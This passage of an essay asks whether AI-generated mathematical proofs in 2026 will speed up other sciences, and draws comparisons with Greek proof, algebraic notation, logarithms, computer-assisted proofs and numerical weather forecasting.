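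Tao explains the mechanism with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Before 2026, a solved problem usually came with a new technique and people who understood it. Scientists could eventually use both, so the number of solved problems was a fair sign of help to come. When a machine can raise that number without supplying the technique or the understanding, forecasters can't rely on it to predict progress in other sciences.

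Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the medallists' objections "will not age well" (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He sees no great harm in needing a community of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs. His view implies that the sciences would still benefit from such proofs, but later.

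David Bessis, a former research mathematician, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that one of his best theorems was almost trivial to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, and other mathematicians developed the definitions into a 700-page book. Bessis thinks the profession rewards theorems but not definitions, so AI could wreck that system of rewards and hardly affect the work that matters.

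Scientists, too, have mostly borrowed definitions from mathematics. Curvature and matrices, for example, were useful to physicists as concepts. On Bessis's view, the number that matters is how many new concepts AI produces, and nobody counts them.

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, mathematics advances by working through a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends on what people want and experience. If the checklist model is right, 2026 was the best year mathematics has ever had. Under the generative encounter model, finishing the list matters less than who writes the next one. Klainerman hopes that scientists will help write it. He cites Poincaré's view that nature raises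 questions mathematicians would never think of alone, and suggests that AI could free mathematicians to look for them. That would help the sciences more than any particular proof, but it depends on how mathematicians choose to spend the time they gain.

### Whether AI can do the explaining

This could change if AI learns to do the later stages itself. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the forecast irresponsible. He argues mainly that models learn from finished texts, which leave out how anyone arrived at a new concept. He also asks what a machine could have optimised in order to discover calculus.

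Arguments of this kind have a poor recent record, and some evidence already points the other way. Sahai says the systems he has worked with produce beautiful new ideas, not just impressive calculations. There is also a test of almost exactly this skill.

Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, collected 29 open problems whose answer has to be an explanation. In a typical problem, an algebraic formula produces a list of numbers, such as 1, 2, 1, 1, and the solver has to find what they count. These count the five staircase paths across a three-by-three grid that never dip below the diagonal, sorted by how many whole squares lie between path and diagonal. One path has no squares, two have one, one has two and one has three. Dealing the five paths at random into groups of those sizes would also match the numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of the match, but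 the grouping would explain nothing, so somebody has to judge whether the rule is natural.

Mathematicians took eight years to find a rule for a harder version of this example. OpenAI's researchers used its internal models to propose solutions to several of the 29 open problems, but experts still have to review those solutions. Cainelli and colleagues also found in tests that leading models could quickly and reliably tell a natural rule from an arbitrary one. These rules are small definitions, not a new Galois theory, but they are new concepts that explain something, and a machine apparently found them.

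Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew a different conclusion from the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Nobody can definitely test whether an explanation is good, so by his reasoning AI's explanations should lag behind its proofs. A model that reliably recognises natural rules would be a partial test and could narrow the gap.

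Aaronson allows that people might leave it to AI to understand and apply new proofs. If they did, human attention would no longer limit the steps from proof to application. A model could read the papers, find one that solves a biologist's imaging problem, and write the software. The biologist wouldn't need to know why the theorem holds, just as most engineers don't know why their numerical methods work.

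Sahai thinks this fails when the stakes are high. If an AI designed a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles no human had thought of, and proved mathematically that the design was safe, the proof would hold only within a model of the plant. Someone would still have to ask whether the real materials behave as the model assumes, and what experiments support that assumption. Sahai accepts that AI might do this work better than people, and that involving people doesn't automatically improve a technical decision. He objects that if AI also decided whether to build the plant, the decision would rest on reasons that no human community understood. He therefore wants society to train many more mathematicians, which takes about ten years for each one.

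## The comparison with the invention of proof and symbolic notation

Earlier changes in how mathematicians work eventually affected other sciences. Two of the oldest are the invention of deductive proof in ancient Greece and the move from words to symbols in Europe between about 1500 and 1700. If AI is a change of that kind, the earlier ones might show how long it will take to affect other sciences.

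Any two large changes resemble each other somehow, so a comparison needs a test before anyone can forecast with it. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What did the change make cheap?
2. What stayed scarce?
3. How long did the sciences take to feel it?
4. What else changed at the same time?

AI has made proofs easy to find and check, but experiments, measurements and people who understand the proofs are still scarce. Forecasters most want to know whether advances in mathematics speed up other sciences. History seldom gives a clear answer because other changes happened at the same time. Algebra and the telescope, for example, spread through Europe in the same decades, so it is hard to separate their effects on 17th-century science.

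### Who makes the comparison

Writers on AI usually mention proof and notation only in passing. Castelvecchi mentions Euclid only to say that computers now contribute the kind of logical reasoning that mathematicians have done for more than 2,300 years. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Moradifam (2026) says that symbolic notation, logarithm tables, calculators and computer algebra shifted the balance between routine calculation and thought. He argues that AI differs from these tools because it takes part in conjecturing and proving as well as carrying out procedures.

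*AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025) likens the next stage of AI to the invention of calculus, whose symbols turned hard reasoning about change into almost mechanical steps. It argues that AI systems need a similar symbolic language for their own reasoning. This proposal for building AI has no bearing on how soon sciences such as chemistry will benefit.

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. It suggests that AI could change mathematics much as algebraic methods did in the 17th century, even if it proved only routine lemmas. The claim was cautious by later standards and concerned only mathematics.

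Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call AI "a natural evolution of human tools" for creating, organising and spreading ideas. But they think it differs from most earlier tools because it can produce results, whereas the printing press, the internet and typesetting software changed how people shared them. AI therefore separates a finished proof from the thinking that used to lie behind it. Klowden and Tao don't discuss notation, which fits this contrast least well because it changed what mathematicians could discover as well as how they wrote it down. Of the older tools, notation may be the closest to AI.

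### What proof added to calculation

People calculated accurately long before they proved anything. On a clay tablet from between 1800 and 1600 BC, a Babylonian scribe drew a square and wrote down the ratio of its diagonal to its side. In decimals the figure is 1.414213, within one part in a million of the true value, the square root of 2.

Greek mathematicians showed that no fraction exactly equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, which is √2. Suppose some fraction *a/b*, in lowest terms, has a square of exactly 2. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and therefore *a* is even and can be written as 2*c*. Then 4*c*² = 2*b*², so *b*² = 2*c*², and *b* is even too. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms can't both be even, so there is no such fraction.

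A scribe could have spent a lifetime calculating ever better fractions without learning this. Enayat (2026) describes the gain well in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explaining that a proof shows that, under the stated assumptions, the conclusion could not have been otherwise.

The historian Reviel Netz, in *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics* (1999), traces Greek deductive proof to two simple tools, diagrams with lettered points and a small stock of fixed phrases. The social setting probably mattered too. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, who connects the Greek idea of proof with the need to persuade people in politics and law.

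Proof made it easier for people to agree, and it let them reason about things they couldn't reach. Once someone had proved a theorem about all triangles, an astronomer could apply it to a triangle with the Sun at one corner, as Aristarchus did around 270 BC. When the Moon is exactly half lit, the Earth, Moon and Sun form a right angle at the Moon, so the angle between the Moon and the Sun in the sky determines the ratio of their distances. Aristarchus took that angle to be 87 degrees and deduced that the Sun is between 18 and 20 times as far away as the Moon. The real angle is about 89.85 degrees, and the ratio is about 390. His geometry was sound, but an error of less than three degrees in one measurement made his ratio too small by a factor of about 20.

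Good measurements were still scarce, and the Greeks got many of theirs from Babylon. Around AD 150 Ptolemy wrote the *Almagest*, which deduces a geometrical model of the heavens and which astronomers used for some 1,400 years. He drew on eclipses that Babylonians had recorded more than eight centuries earlier. His figure for the average length of a lunar month also came from Babylon and was right to within a second. Babylonian astronomers had predicted eclipses and planetary positions by doing arithmetic on long records, without geometrical proofs.

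How long it took to apply proof successfully to another science depended on the science. Archimedes deduced the law of the lever and the rules of floating bodies within about 50 years of Euclid's *Elements* (around 300 BC). Both concern things at rest, where much can be deduced from a few obvious assumptions. Nobody did the same successfully for falling bodies until Galileo, more than 1,900 years after Euclid, and he had to make careful measurements first.

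Ancient scientists also relied on proofs that someone had organised. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that people remember Euclid less for new discoveries than for organising known results. Greek mathematicians had been proving theorems for more than a century before him. Tao values this slow stage of organising most, and adds that AI depends on it, because the models learned from theories that people had rebuilt and tidied over centuries.

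The comparison with proof is a weak guide to the present because the Greeks introduced a new standard for what counts as established, while AI systems meet an existing standard much faster. The sciences also had access to proved theorems before AI.

### From words to symbols

Around 820, the Baghdad scholar al-Khwarizmi explained entirely in words how to solve the problem "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine", where the root is the unknown number and the square is that number times itself. He halved the number of roots to get five, multiplied five by itself to get twenty-five, and added that to thirty-nine to get sixty-four. He then took the square root of sixty-four, which is eight, and subtracted five to get the answer, three.

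He justified the recipe with a drawing of a square whose side is the unknown, with a strip five units wide attached to each of two adjacent sides. The square and strips have a total area of 39 and form a larger square missing a five-by-five corner. Adding the corner brings the area to 64, so the larger square has sides of eight and the original has sides of three.

A modern student writes:

*x² + 10x = 39*

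*x² + 10x + 25 = 64*

*(x + 5)² = 64*

*x + 5 = 8, so x = 3*

(There is a second solution, −13, but al-Khwarizmi didn't use negative numbers.)

The steps are the same as his, so here the symbols only make the working shorter. They help more with another problem al-Khwarizmi solved, "a square and twenty-one equal ten roots", for which he needed a different recipe and a different drawing. Because he allowed only positive quantities, he had to sort such equations into six types, each with its own rule. In symbols the problem is x² − 10x = −21, and the student can solve it by the same method as before. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x − 5)² = 4, so x is 3 or 7.

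Later mathematicians introduced letters for the unknown, but the other numbers in an equation were still particular ones. An author could explain a method only by working examples and trusting readers to see the pattern. In 1591 François Viète used letters for the known numbers as well, vowels for unknowns and consonants for knowns. With that step one line could cover every case. In today's letters, if x² + bx = c, then

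*x = √(c + (b/2)²) − b/2*

With b = 10 and c = 39 this gives 3. People can also study the formula itself and see, for instance, that there is no real solution when c + (b/2)² is negative, which is hard even to state in al-Khwarizmi's language.

In 1637 René Descartes gave algebra nearly its modern notation, with x and y for unknowns and raised numbers for powers, and used it to turn geometry into equations. For example, a circle of radius 5 around the origin has the equation x² + y² = 25, and algebra can show where it crosses the straight line y = x + 1 without a drawing. Replacing y in the circle's equation with x + 1 gives an equation that simplifies to x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, and the crossing points are (3, 4) and (−4, −3).

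Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz did something similar for rates of change. In his notation, published in 1684, dy/dx is the rate at which y changes as x changes. If y depends on u, and u depends on x, then

*dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx*

In the chain rule, dy/dx = dy/du · du/dx, the two du's appear to cancel. They aren't ordinary numbers, so this isn't a proof, but the notation leads people to a correct rule. For example, if y = (3x + 1)² and u = 3x + 1, then dy/du is 2u and du/dx is 3, so dy/dx is 6(3x + 1). In *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, the mathematician Wang calls backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, a glorified version of this rule.

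Wang also notes that the calculus of Newton and Leibniz fell far short of modern standards of proof. Scientists used the method for well over a century before mathematicians made it rigorous. AI in 2026, by contrast, produced many proofs but rather few methods.

### Newton's dots in Britain

Isaac Newton invented calculus independently of Leibniz and marked a rate of change with a dot over the letter, as in ẏ. A bitter quarrel over who had been first made notation a matter of loyalty, and British mathematicians kept Newton's dots for about a century after mathematicians on the Continent had adopted Leibniz's symbols. This looks like a natural experiment in which two groups used different notation for the same theory.

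The dots might plausibly have held people back because a dot normally means change over time. The height of a vibrating string depends on both time and position along the string, and the equation for its motion relates the two rates of change. Leibniz's symbols name the variable, so a mathematician can write both rates side by side.

The history seems to fit the idea that better notation speeds up science. During the 18th century Leonhard Euler, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Pierre-Simon Laplace, all on the Continent, rebuilt mechanics and astronomy on differential equations. In 1808 the Scottish mathematician John Playfair estimated that hardly a dozen people in Britain could read Laplace's major work on the motions of the planets with any ease. A few years later a group of Cambridge students, including Charles Babbage, began campaigning for Leibniz's notation, and in 1817 one of them, George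 Peacock, introduced it into the university's examinations. By the 1840s Cambridge had trained George Stokes, of the Navier–Stokes equations.

Historians doubt that the dot notation caused all of this. Academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg paid Euler and others to do research full time, and Britain had few such posts. British mathematicians also did good work with dots: Brook Taylor published the Taylor series in 1715, and French mathematicians learned from Colin Maclaurin's treatise of 1742. The British had kept Newton's preference for geometry as well as his notation, so the two groups differed in their whole approach. In his 1989 history of British calculus, Niccolò Guicciardini finds that reform began in Scotland and in the military schools before the Cambridge students took it up.

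A comparison of two groups that differ in half a dozen ways can't isolate one cause. Notation probably mattered, especially for problems with several variables, but nobody knows whether it accounts for a tenth of the gap or half.

### Notation and the scientific revolution

Algebra spread in the same decades in which Galileo, Johannes Kepler and others transformed astronomy and physics, but their books mostly don't support the idea that algebra caused the transformation.

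Galileo published his law of falling bodies in 1638. He had let a ball roll down a sloping groove, timed it by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel, and found that the distance grows as the square of the time. Physicists now write the law as d = ½gt², but Galileo argued in the Greek manner, using ratios between the lengths of lines and no equations.

Kepler's work on Mars depended on better data. Tycho Brahe had spent decades measuring the positions of planets without a telescope, using large instruments accurate to about two arcminutes (the full Moon is about 30 across). Kepler built a model of Mars's orbit that missed some of these positions by eight arcminutes. Ptolemy's observations were accurate only to about ten, so an astronomer relying on them would have had no reason to reject the model. Kepler rejected it, and in 1609 he published an elliptical orbit instead, using a curve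 that Greek geometers had studied some 1,800 years earlier. The telescope added a different kind of evidence in 1610, when Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter.

Newton had mastered the new algebra but disliked it. Quanta Magazine quotes his complaint that algebraic methods were "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea". His *Principia* of 1687, which explains the motions of the planets, consists largely of geometrical arguments. He later claimed to have found most of its results with his calculus and then rewritten them as geometry, but little in his surviving drafts supports this.

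Symbols became indispensable to physics in the following century. Around 1750 Euler wrote Newton's second law as a set of differential equations that apply to any moving body, and in the same decade he did the same for fluids without viscosity. This was about 160 years after Viète and about 70 after Leibniz's first paper on calculus. By then a good student could set up problems that had once required someone of Newton's ability.

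Symbolic notation had made it easy to state the problem of when Halley's comet would return, and the bottleneck became calculating the answer. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet, seen in 1682, would return around 1758. To fix the date, Alexis Clairaut had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. He had the equations, but he, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent about six months on the arithmetic, even with logarithm tables. They predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, and it did so on March 13.

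### What notation does for thought

Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and Fields medallist, explains why well-chosen symbols help people think. One of his examples is the sign ≡, which Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced for numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. On a 12-hour clock, 17 o'clock is 5 o'clock, and Gauss would write 17 ≡ 5 (modulo 12). He made the sign look like = because many habits of ordinary arithmetic carry over. For instance, 17 ≡ 5 and 14 ≡ 2, so 17 × 14 ≡ 5 × 2. The first product is 238, which leaves remainder 10 when divided by 12, and the second is 10.

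The resemblance can also mislead. For example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 leave the same remainder modulo 12, but 3 and 9 do not, so the 2s cannot be cancelled. When the modulus is prime, it is safe to divide by anything except zero. Number theorists therefore like to work with one prime at a time, where nearly everything they learned at school still applies. Venkatesh says he made an invalid division of this kind while solving a competition problem for the essay, and noticed it only when he wrote the argument out.

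AlphaProof had solved the same problem, which is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large. Only a = b = 1 works. Venkatesh started with an unknown prime and worked step by step to the number ab + 1. AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1 from the start, and so treated all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, although division modulo ab + 1 often fails. Venkatesh suspects that working prime by prime is a concept suited to human memory and schooling, and that a machine doesn't particularly need it.

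His more worrying suggestion is that people invent concepts partly to save themselves work, and a machine that does the work removes that reason. His example is a paper he co-wrote, which has an elaborate theoretical appendix to determine whether one number was positive or negative. He writes that he and his co-author wouldn't have bothered if a computer could have settled it.

Work done to make hand calculation easier has sometimes proved useful much later. In the 1890s Heinrich Weber, who calculated by hand, preferred a clumsy-looking family of functions to the single function that modern textbooks use. At one input he needed, the value of his function is a root of a cubic equation whose coefficients are no bigger than 2, while the equation for the standard function has a coefficient with 15 digits. With a computer, this advantage would hardly have mattered. Yet in 1952 Kurt Heegner used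 the relations among Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's.

Wang has an older example. Italian mathematicians of the 16th century staked their careers on solving equations, a task that software now does in an instant. Their formula for cubic equations had an odd side effect. Applied to x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

*x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)*

and negative numbers have no ordinary square roots. But x = 4 plainly works, since 64 = 60 + 4. Rafael Bombelli found that if one calculates with √−1 as though it were a number, the two parts become 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. Complex numbers, which physicists and electrical engineers now use every day, became respectable partly because of puzzles like this. Someone with a machine that simply printed 4 would have had less reason to think about √−121.

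These cases come with the usual caveat that people forget the laborious theories that led nowhere. Machines may also take over the role of notation and leave people freer to think. Heather Macbeth of Imperial College London, who compares ordinary proofs with Lean versions, tells Quanta Magazine that Lean lets mathematicians pack routine steps into automated procedures and write at a higher level. Windows on Theory makes a similar case for optimism, arguing that people have always coped with complexity by inventing stronger abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics with brains much like those of cave dwellers. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal is less sure, and tells Quanta that his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty".

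### Answers without understanding

Notation helped people understand mathematics faster, while a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands. This is the main difference between the two changes, but it is less clear-cut than it sounds.

Newton objected, with some justification, that people who pushed symbols around in algebra couldn't know what they were doing. The historian Jeremy Gray says that a person doing the algebra is "working blind in a way", without the picture that a geometrical argument gives. In the example of the circle and the line, the student finds the crossing points without seeing why there are two. Mathematicians came to accept this, and Quanta Magazine compares their attitude to algebraic methods today with a builder's attitude to a power tool.

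A student who uses algebra to find where a line crosses a circle, without picturing either, can still check every step and solve the problem for a different line the next day. A reader who learns from a computer that the Riemann hypothesis is true gains no such skill.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) uses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's division of a mathematical practice into its language, its accepted statements, its accepted ways of reasoning, the questions it thinks important, and its standards and aims. For Kitcher, progress means changing the practice as a whole, not just adding accepted statements. Viète, Descartes and Leibniz changed the language of mathematics, and its reasoning and questions soon changed too. Most of what AI produced in 2026 added to the accepted statements.

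A machine's proof can contain hidden ways of reasoning that people could learn, and some evidence suggests that these differ from human ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), researchers had language models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what Euclid's system made available at each point. They then compared the earlier results that each proof relied on. Two AI versions resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI version resembled Euclid's, and the difference was more likely to appear in complicated proofs. An unfamiliar approach may be worth learning, but it will take longer to learn.

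An AI model's proof of Erdős problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers, is the closest a machine has come so far to doing for people what a new notation did. Castelvecchi reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in the language of probability. The model kept to the original statement, but its proof turned out to contain a link between the numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared this to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of habit and taste. A good language makes certain steps easy, but it can also keep a field from trying others. However, the mathematicians who built on the proof were specialists who already knew the problem well, and the proof was short enough for them to read.

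## The comparison with calculating tables and computers

After the first round of First Proof, the test on research-level problems, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that AI is very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine. The effect of computers on the sciences is much easier to trace than the effect of notation, because weather offices and economists have kept figures.

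*Machine assisted proof* (Tao, 2024) places AI in a long line of calculating aids that starts with the abacus. For most of that history, computers were people. In the 1920s the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a team of human computers model the flow of water around the Afsluitdijk, a large dam then under construction. In his 2024 talk *AI in Mathematics Evolution*, Tao says that during the Second World War people measured computing power in "kilogirls", the work that 1,000 young women with adding machines could do in an hour. Machines later took over this work, as well as the calculation of navigation tables, which Tao says mathematicians had to do in the age of sail.

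### Logarithms

In 1614 the Scottish mathematician John Napier published the first tables of logarithms. The logarithm of a number, in the version that soon became standard, is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. Multiplying two powers of 10 means adding the exponents, so a table of logarithms turns multiplication into addition. To multiply 2.34 by 5.67:

*log 2.34 = 0.3692 and log 5.67 = 0.7536*

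*0.3692 + 0.7536 = 1.1228*

The number whose logarithm is 1.1228 is 13.27, and the exact product is 13.2678. For two seven-digit numbers, long multiplication takes 49 small products and many additions, while the table takes three look-ups and one addition. Logarithms also turn division into subtraction and taking a square root into halving.

Astronomers gained most from logarithms because they had to multiply so many long numbers. Kepler took them up eagerly and published his own logarithm tables in 1624. His old teacher Michael Mästlin reportedly thought it unbecoming for a professor of mathematics to be so pleased about a shortcut. Kepler also used logarithms in the *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, from which astronomers could calculate a planet's position on a given date.

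Logarithms came too late for Kepler's first two laws. In 1609, five years before Napier's book, Kepler announced that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He did the arithmetic by hand, and told his readers he had been through one tedious calculation at least seventy times. His third law, published in 1619, is that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple proportion. If Earth's year and distance are the units, the logarithm of the year is one and a half times the logarithm of the distance. Logarithms may have helped him see the law, but nobody has shown that they did.

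All three laws depended on Tycho Brahe's observations. Kepler's first theory was that the five Platonic solids (perfectly regular solids such as the cube) fitted exactly between the spheres of the six known planets. Tycho's data ruled out that theory and, later, a circular orbit for Mars. Tycho could not have collected his measurements much faster. Mars is easiest to measure when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, which happens about every 26 months, so Tycho had ten such occasions in 20 years.

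The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened an interview with Tao in March 2026 under the heading "Kepler was a high temperature LLM", meaning a language model set to give more random answers. The blog New Savanna (2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel argues that models could try random relationships for twenty years, as Kepler did, as long as there is a dataset like Tycho's to test them against. Tao partly agrees. The podcast site StationLM quotes him saying that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero".

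Patel's condition matters more than his comparison. If ideas took no effort to produce, a modern Kepler might need an afternoon instead of twenty years, but he would still need Tycho's twenty years of observations first. Even with good data, a quick test can reject the right idea. In a talk published in Chinese translation in September 2026, Tao says that Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first predicted the planets less well than the Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been adjusting for centuries. An AI that had proposed the Sun-centred system before anyone thought of elliptical orbits might have discarded it because it fitted the data badly.

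### Conjectures from computed data

Tables also gave mathematicians something to look for patterns in. Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, tells how two human computers, Felkel and Vega, published the factors of the whole numbers up to 408,000 in 1776 and 1777. Anyone with the tables could count the primes below a given number N. Adrien-Marie Legendre did so and guessed a formula:

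*number of primes below N ≈ N / (ln N − 1.08366)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which uses 2.718… as its base instead of 10. For N = 100,000 the formula gives 9,588, and the true count is 9,592. The young Gauss had apparently found a similar rule by himself. In 1896, about a century after the guess, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the main part, that the count grows like N / ln N. The figure 1.08366 depended on where the tables stopped. For very large N the best value is exactly 1, which no table of that size could have shown.

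Electronic computers made such data much easier to produce. In 1957 the University of Cambridge bought a computer called EDSAC II, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer ran it overnight to count solutions to equations such as y² = x³ + x + 37, where the two sides only had to leave the same remainder after division by a prime. For the prime 5 there are three solutions: x = 1 with y = 2 or 3, and x = 4 with y = 0. From the counts, he and Bryan Birch noticed that equations with more solutions in fractions also tended to have more of these remainder solutions. They turned the pattern into an exact conjecture, which became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and was still unproved when Buzzard wrote.

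During the day, oceanographers used the same machine for calculations that led towards the modern theory of plate tectonics. One computer helped number theory and earth science in the same years, though neither subject was of use to the other. If AI speeds up mathematics and the empirical sciences together, it may well do so in the same way, without the theorems contributing to the science.

### Computers inside proofs

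In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They compiled a list of 1,834 arrangements of regions and proved that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They also proved that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five. A smallest five-colour map therefore can't exist.

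The computer took over a thousand hours to check that the arrangements allowed the shrinking. People did the other half by hand, on hundreds of pages of microfiche, and Haken's daughter Dorothea Blostein did much of the checking. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) explains that the proof was controversial because no human could feasibly repeat the computer's part. But two earlier human proofs of the same theorem, from 1879 and 1880, had each stood for 11 years before anyone found the mistake. Appel and Haken corrected some smaller errors of their own in a 1989 book. Another team cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Benjamin Werner and Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof.

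The Kepler conjecture was an even harder case. In 1611 Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of programs and data. Math Scholar's *Computation, AI and the future of mathematics* reports that the argument had to deal with roughly 5,000 configurations of spheres. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the computer ruled out the possible counterexamples by solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are optimisation problems with simple constraints.

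Twelve referees worked on the paper for four years. They said they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't vouch for the calculations, and the journal published it with a warning to that effect. Hales responded by organising a formal proof. He expected it to take 20 years, but with 21 collaborators it took 11. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Hales, Adams and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors, and that the hardest part takes a computer about 5,000 hours to check.

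| | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Proof announced | 1976 | 1998 |
| Cases | 1,834 arrangements of regions | about 5,000 configurations of spheres |
| Machine time | over 1,000 hours | about 5,000 hours for the hardest part of the formal proof |
| Full version in print | 1989 | 2006 |
| Formal proof finished | 2005 | 2014 |
| Announcement to formal proof | 29 years | 16 years |

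For the Riemann hypothesis, the same wait was about a day, because Claude wrote its proof in Lean from the start. AI has removed that delay, but it hasn't yet removed the wait for an explanation. There is still no explanation for the theorem that Appel and Haken proved by computer half a century ago. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that their proof made the answer look like a monstrous coincidence, and 45 years after it appeared there was still no proof that avoided checking a large number of cases.

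Nor did either theorem change how anyone prints maps or stacks oranges. The sciences gained from computers by using them for their own calculations.

### Weather forecasting

The weather is the best place to measure that gain, because every forecast can be checked against what happened. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) starts around 1900, when Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from measurements of the current atmosphere. Nobody could then do the arithmetic in time. In 1950 a group at Princeton ran the first forecasts on an electronic computer, for days that had already passed, and in 1954 a group in Stockholm made the first computer forecasts of weather that had not yet happened. Forecasters did not have computers fast enough for the full equations until the 1970s.

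Since then, the range at which forecasts are useful has grown slowly and steadily, by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* says that a one-week forecast today is as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980. It also says that fifty years ago a forecast for more than one day ahead was of doubtful use. About 20 years of computer forecasting had therefore given people very little they could plan by.

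Part of the gain came from faster computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied five fields (weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go) and attributes half or more of the improvement in each to computing power. Since 1990 the computing power used in these fields has grown by between 38% and 145% a year. Even the lowest rate multiplies it by 25 in a decade, and in that time weather forecasts gain one day of useful range.

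Large increases in computing power extend weather forecasts only a little, for two reasons. Forecasters calculate on a grid, and halving the spacing in both horizontal directions requires four times as many points and time steps half as long, which makes eight times the work. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow. If errors double every two days, for example, each extra day of useful forecast requires reducing the starting errors by a further 30% or so. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for forecasting severe weather at one to two weeks.

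Better physics also helped. Forecasters approximate clouds and thunderstorms with formulas, as engineers do with small swirls, and they have improved these formulas for decades. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of computing, because finer grids require different formulas and the 2022 study counts algorithm changes as part of the gain from computing when they were needed to use the extra power.

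The share that came from satellites is easier to see when the two hemispheres are compared. The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, so its forecasts were worse for a long time. Around 2000, Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that northern forecasts had gained about a day in ten years, while southern ones had gained about a day in three. Both hemispheres' forecasts come from the same global models on the same computers, so faster computers alone would have improved both. The gap closed after 1999, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to a breakthrough in using satellite data.

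The satellites had been sending down large amounts of data since the 1980s, but forecasters lacked a way to combine millions of scattered readings into one physically consistent picture of the atmosphere. Four-dimensional variational assimilation solved this by finding the starting state from which the forecasting model comes closest to everything the instruments recorded over several hours. The method borrows from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, and took more than ten years to develop. The European forecasting centre put it into use in 1997. Here slow progress in mathematics did hold a science back, and a faster mathematician might have saved it several years. But the method would have been useless without the satellites and computers.

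Weather forecasting is about as favourable a case for computers as the empirical sciences offer. Forecasters had their equations from the start and can check their predictions against the weather every day, around the world, whereas biologists have neither advantage.

### The productivity figures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in the United States grew by only roughly 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, slower than before computers became common. It then grew at nearly 3% a year for about a decade before slowing again. Economists credit computers with much of that faster growth. The economic historian Paul David compared the delay with that of the electric motor, which did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them around it.

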